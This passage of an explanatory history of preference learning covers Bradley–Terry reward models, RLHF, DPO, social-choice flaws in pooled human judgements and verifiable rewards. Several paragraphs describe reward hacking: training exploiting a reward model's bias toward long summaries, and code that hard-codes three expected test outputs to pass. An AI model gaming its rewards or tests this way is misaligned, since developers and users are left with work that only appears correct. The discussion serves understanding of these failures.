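A model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way beat the human-written summaries in 61 percent of comparisons, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated such summaries won 43 percent. Part of the gain came from the length of the summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate of the largest model trained on comparisons by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent.

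Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of weakening the penalty. Summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher predicted scores went with summaries that people liked less. Training can exploit errors in the reward model, such as its bias towards long summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

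In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of requests, such as writing stories and answering questions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs from each ranking.

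These 36 pairs depend on one another, because one misplaced answer can reverse up to eight of them. Luce's rule can also be applied to a whole ranking, usually called the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. If answers A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38. Ouyang and colleagues kept the pairs but processed each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses. When they had shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the training data.

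Judges preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. To test whether the rewards reflected only the preferences of particular judges, the researchers trained reward models on the choices of four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. The contractors evidently shared many standards, but they had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues themselves claimed to have captured the preferences of a specific group rather than "human values" in general.

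### Direct preference optimisation

These projects fitted a reward model and then used it for reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues combined the two stages in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, keeps the Bradley–Terry model of human choice but needs no separate reward model.

1. Start with the usual goal, which is to maximise the expected value of r − β ln(π/ρ). For a prompt x, the best policy gives an answer y the probability π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1.
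2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).
3. Z(x) would be very expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels.
4. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is therefore 1/(1 + e^−d), where d = β ln[π(A)/ρ(A)] − β ln[π(B)/ρ(B)].

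The program adjusts the language model's own probabilities until this formula fits the recorded choices. Suppose β is 0.5 and two thirds of people choose A over B. Before training, π equals ρ, so d is 0 and the formula gives 1/2. If training doubles A's probability and halves B's, d becomes 0.5 × ln 4 ≈ 0.69, and the formula gives the observed 2/3.

If everyone chooses A, no finite d fits perfectly, and widening the gap always improves the fit, whatever the value of β. This is common because most pairs are judged only once, so the recorded frequency is either 0 or 1. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite work by Azar and co-authors on the overfitting that can result. In practice, sharing weights between prompts and stopping training early limit this overfitting.

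The cancellation in step 3 also means that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a good poem deserves a higher reward than a good recipe, just as separate menus of drinks and fruit cannot show whether tea is stronger than an apple. Sun and colleagues propose asking people to compare answers to different prompts, which would allow rewards to be compared across prompts. They also expect such answers to differ more in quality, so that people make fewer mistakes when comparing them.

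Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion weights. It matched or outperformed the two-stage method at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and holding short dialogues. The advantage may not extend to larger projects. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and co-authors in which two-stage training performed better.

### One score for many judges

Suppose 60 percent of judges choose A over B. The fitted scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, whether every judge wavers or one camp firmly prefers A and the other B. The usual program could not distinguish these cases even if each judge answered repeatedly. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the program discards the judges' identities and fits an average judge who may resemble no actual one.

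Pooling can also put the answers in the wrong order. For example, 60 percent of people might gain 4 units of utility from getting A instead of B, while the other 40 percent lose 8. This example assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, which was not true of the utility scales earlier in this history.

| Group | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 4 | 98.2% |
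| 40 percent | −8 | 0.03% |
| Everyone | −0.8 on average | 58.9% |

B's average utility is 0.8 higher than A's, but people choose A 58.9 percent of the time, so A's fitted score is 0.36 higher than B's. This happens because once a person almost always chooses B, making A even worse for her has almost no effect on the data.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) gives the example of students who want information about financial aid. A minority from poorer families care a great deal about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to low-income students. A reward fitted to everyone's choices gives too little weight to the minority's strong interest.

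They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the voting-theory term for an answer's average share of wins against its rivals. As in the tournament of Ann, Ben and Cas, the best-fitting strengths reproduce each player's total wins, so if every pair meets equally often, the player with more wins has the higher strength. Each person's count depends on how many alternatives an answer beats and hardly changes once the answer beats nearly all of them, so it underweights very high and very low utilities.

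The Borda count can also rank one answer above another that a majority of judges prefer. If 60 percent of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, then B scores higher than A, although 60 percent prefer A to B.

| Answer | Average share of wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

A beats each rival in 60 percent of choices, yet B gets the highest score because it beats C every time. The model predicts that B will beat A 58 percent of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known defect of Borda voting. B may still be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer did not choose to compromise. If C had been missing from the data, A would have come first.

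Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of features, the form McFadden used. They considered two modest requirements:

- Pareto optimality: if every judge prefers one answer to another, it should rank higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking, the reward should give that ranking.

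*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) recounts that the best-fitting weighted sum can break both requirements. It can break the first because the same few weights have to fit every pair at once, so weights that fit most of the data well may rank two answers in the opposite order from the one everyone agrees on. Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that meets both.

Sometimes no ranking can match the majority's preferences. If a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these frequencies as an example of preferences that a single score for each answer cannot fit. To match each frequency,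 the two scores would have to differ by ln 2, so the differences around the circle would add up to 3 ln 2, but differences between scores around a circle always add up to zero. The program does best by giving all three answers the same score, which results in an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the exact frequencies.

Dong and colleagues argue that a reward model with more features can face a harder task, because a model with too few features to distinguish A from C never has to fit people's preference for C. In experiments that included jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. However, a model with more features could ignore the extra ones and produce the same scores as a simpler model, so its best possible fit is never worse. Its higher error probably reflects limited data or imperfect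 training as well as disagreement among judges.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the usual practice. They first explain that pooling is harmless when every answer has one true utility and judges disagree only because of personal errors, which follow independent Gumbel distributions. Under these assumptions, and if similar answers have similar utilities, they prove that a neural network's estimates of utility differences approach the true values as comparisons accumulate.

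That matters because an answer in a training set typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate its utility from, so the network has to use information from similar answers. By contrast, in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers from competing language models, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 each.

Sun and colleagues then argue that developers don't need true utilities, because a program can pick the best of several answers using any score that ranks them in the same order. They propose a simpler method that labels each answer as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log odds as the score. They compared it with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs and recommend it as a more flexible alternative.

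Their argument works for picking the best of a batch, but training with a penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If two answers were equally likely before training and have scores of 2 and 1, the best policy with β = 1 gives the first a probability of 73 percent. Cubing the scores to 8 and 1 keeps their order but raises that probability to 99.9 percent. The gaps also matter when an answer may turn out well or badly, as with the risky action in Knox's counterexample.

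Trying to learn only the order of the answers doesn't help either when the judgments are pooled from people who want different things. In the example where 60 percent gain 4 and 40 percent lose 8, the learned order is the reverse of the order by average utility. The classifier has the same problem because it estimates an answer's chance of beating a random other answer, which is again the Borda count.

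### Alternatives to Bradley–Terry

A developer who wants to keep a single reward can fit it differently. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reweighted the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss to guarantee both of the requirements that Ge and colleagues studied. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) introduces another method for fitting rewards that are weighted sums, which produced fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit on artificial and real data. These methods respect majorities better, but a majority can still outvote a minority that has much more at stake.

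Another approach replaces each answer's score with a probability distribution, much as Thurstone gave every item its own dispersion in 1927. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the distribution's spread to detect hidden disagreement, so that a developer can distinguish an answer everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats rewards as probabilistic and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of its model. Developers who use these distributions still have to decide whose preferences to follow when people disagree.

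Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors developed, does not use scores. It fits a model that predicts the winner of any pair, then searches for a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. For the three answers that beat each other in a circle, that policy picks each a third of the time. The method can therefore handle cycles, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists among the ways people violate the Bradley–Terry model. But when 60 percent of people prefer A to B, the winning policy always gives A, however much worse A is for the other 40 percent.

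Taking account of minorities requires information about who is answering, which pairwise comparisons alone do not provide. If half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it also does if all six possible rankings are equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first puts B first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and co-authors that pairs cannot identify such types of judges, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Ouyang and colleagues had collected such rankings, but their loss function broke them into pairs.

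*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tests what a developer gains by learning from each group separately. It measures "distortion", the ratio between the value of the best outcome available to a group and the value of the one it gets, so 1 is perfect. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group in two simulations, one based on coffee ratings and the other on text ratings.

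| Method | Coffee | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by group | 1.093 | 1.059 |
| One pooled reward | 1.227 | 1.318 |
| Nash learning | 1.267 | 1.316 |

The first two methods had an advantage over Nash learning because they could choose which comparisons to request. When all the methods had the same fixed set of comparisons, learning by group still did best, with 1.105 and 1.103. The evidence favours learning by group, but the choices were simulated from the Bradley–Terry model, and each judge's group was known. A company that collects answers from strangers may not know which groups are relevant or how to weigh them.

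Ratings can supply information that choices leave out, but people differ in how they use a scale from 0 to 100. *PEBS* proposes a correction for each judge, based partly on that judge's ratings and partly on everyone's. The correction makes ratings more consistent, but it cannot show that a generous judge benefits more from a good answer than a strict judge does.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines comparisons with separate ratings of several attributes. It proves that reducing the error in the ratings also lowers an upper limit on how often the model puts two answers in the wrong order. This supports keeping Bradley–Terry and adding information to it. By 2026, none of these alternatives had replaced Bradley–Terry as the usual starting point. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes the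 standard approach as fitting a reward model to pairs and then applying reinforcement learning, and notes that this recovers the true scores only when the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some questions, developers have gone back to programmed rewards. A program can compare the final line of a language model's response with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or run the model's code on test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the Tülu 3 project with introducing this method to general-purpose assistants and DeepSeek-R1 with scaling it up.

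The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model R1 in January 2025. During its training, the model wrote several solutions to the same problem, and a program gave each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so people did not have to show the model how to reason or compare its attempts themselves. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. DeepSeek's version of the algorithm also divides these differences by their standard deviation. The algorithm then makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely.

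DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this stage because long training tends to exploit their errors, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with summaries. A program that checks a sum doesn't give longer answers higher scores, and it needs very little computation, which matters when a model produces millions of attempts.

Programmed rewards still have their old problems, however. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still earn 1. If the tests for a piece of code cover only three inputs, code that stores the three expected outputs will pass. If the model never solves a problem, every attempt earns 0 and it learns nothing, like the agent in Enduro that hardly ever overtook a car. Most requests also have no answer that a program could look up.

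### How developers combine rewards in 2026

According to Lambert's September 2026 edition, developers now train a language model in many stages, using three kinds of optimisation after it has learned to predict text:

| Training | Source of the signal | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | Format and following instructions |
| Preference fine-tuning | Choices between answers | Style and qualities that are hard to define |
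| Verifiable rewards | Programs that check answers | Mathematics, code and other checkable tasks |

Developers therefore no longer use the complete recipes from the projects of 2019 to 2022, but they still use parts of them. Lambert describes learning from human preferences as the dominant method in the second row but only one part of the whole. He also warns that large companies keep much of their best research private, so outsiders know the general plan better than the proportions of its parts.

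DeepSeek had already mixed the two kinds of reward within one stage. In the last round of training for R1, programs checked the answers to reasoning problems, while reward models fitted to preferences scored the answers to general requests. Because each prompt had its own kind of reward, nobody had to decide how far a high preference score should make up for a wrong answer.

A developer who adds the checker's reward and the reward model's score for the same answer must decide how to weight them. Suppose a correct but curt answer gets 1 from the checker and −0.5 from the reward model, for a total of 0.5. A wrong but charming answer gets 0 and 1, so its total is higher. If the developer halves the reward model's scores, the totals become 0.75 and 0.5, and the correct answer scores higher. The unit of a fitted reward is arbitrary, so the human choices used to fit it cannot determine how much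 charm should count relative to correctness unless people also compare answers that differ in both.

Other language models now supply many of the judgements. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described an early form in which a language model compared answers for safety using guidelines written by people. Lambert's textbook covers both models that act as judges and rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 1 for plain language. A judging model identifies which criteria an answer meets, and the program adds up the points.

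This extends automatic scoring to answers that no simple program can check, at far less cost than human judges. The score is again a weighted sum of attributes, and somebody has to choose the weights. In this rubric, an answer that gives only the correct dose scores 5, and one that has the wrong dose but meets the other two criteria scores 4. If the warning were worth 5 points, the dangerous answer with the wrong dose would score higher. A developer could estimate the points from doctors' choices between answers, as McFadden estimated the weights on walking and cost from commuters' choices, provided the examples included enough answers with the right dose but no warning, and enough with a warning but the wrong dose.
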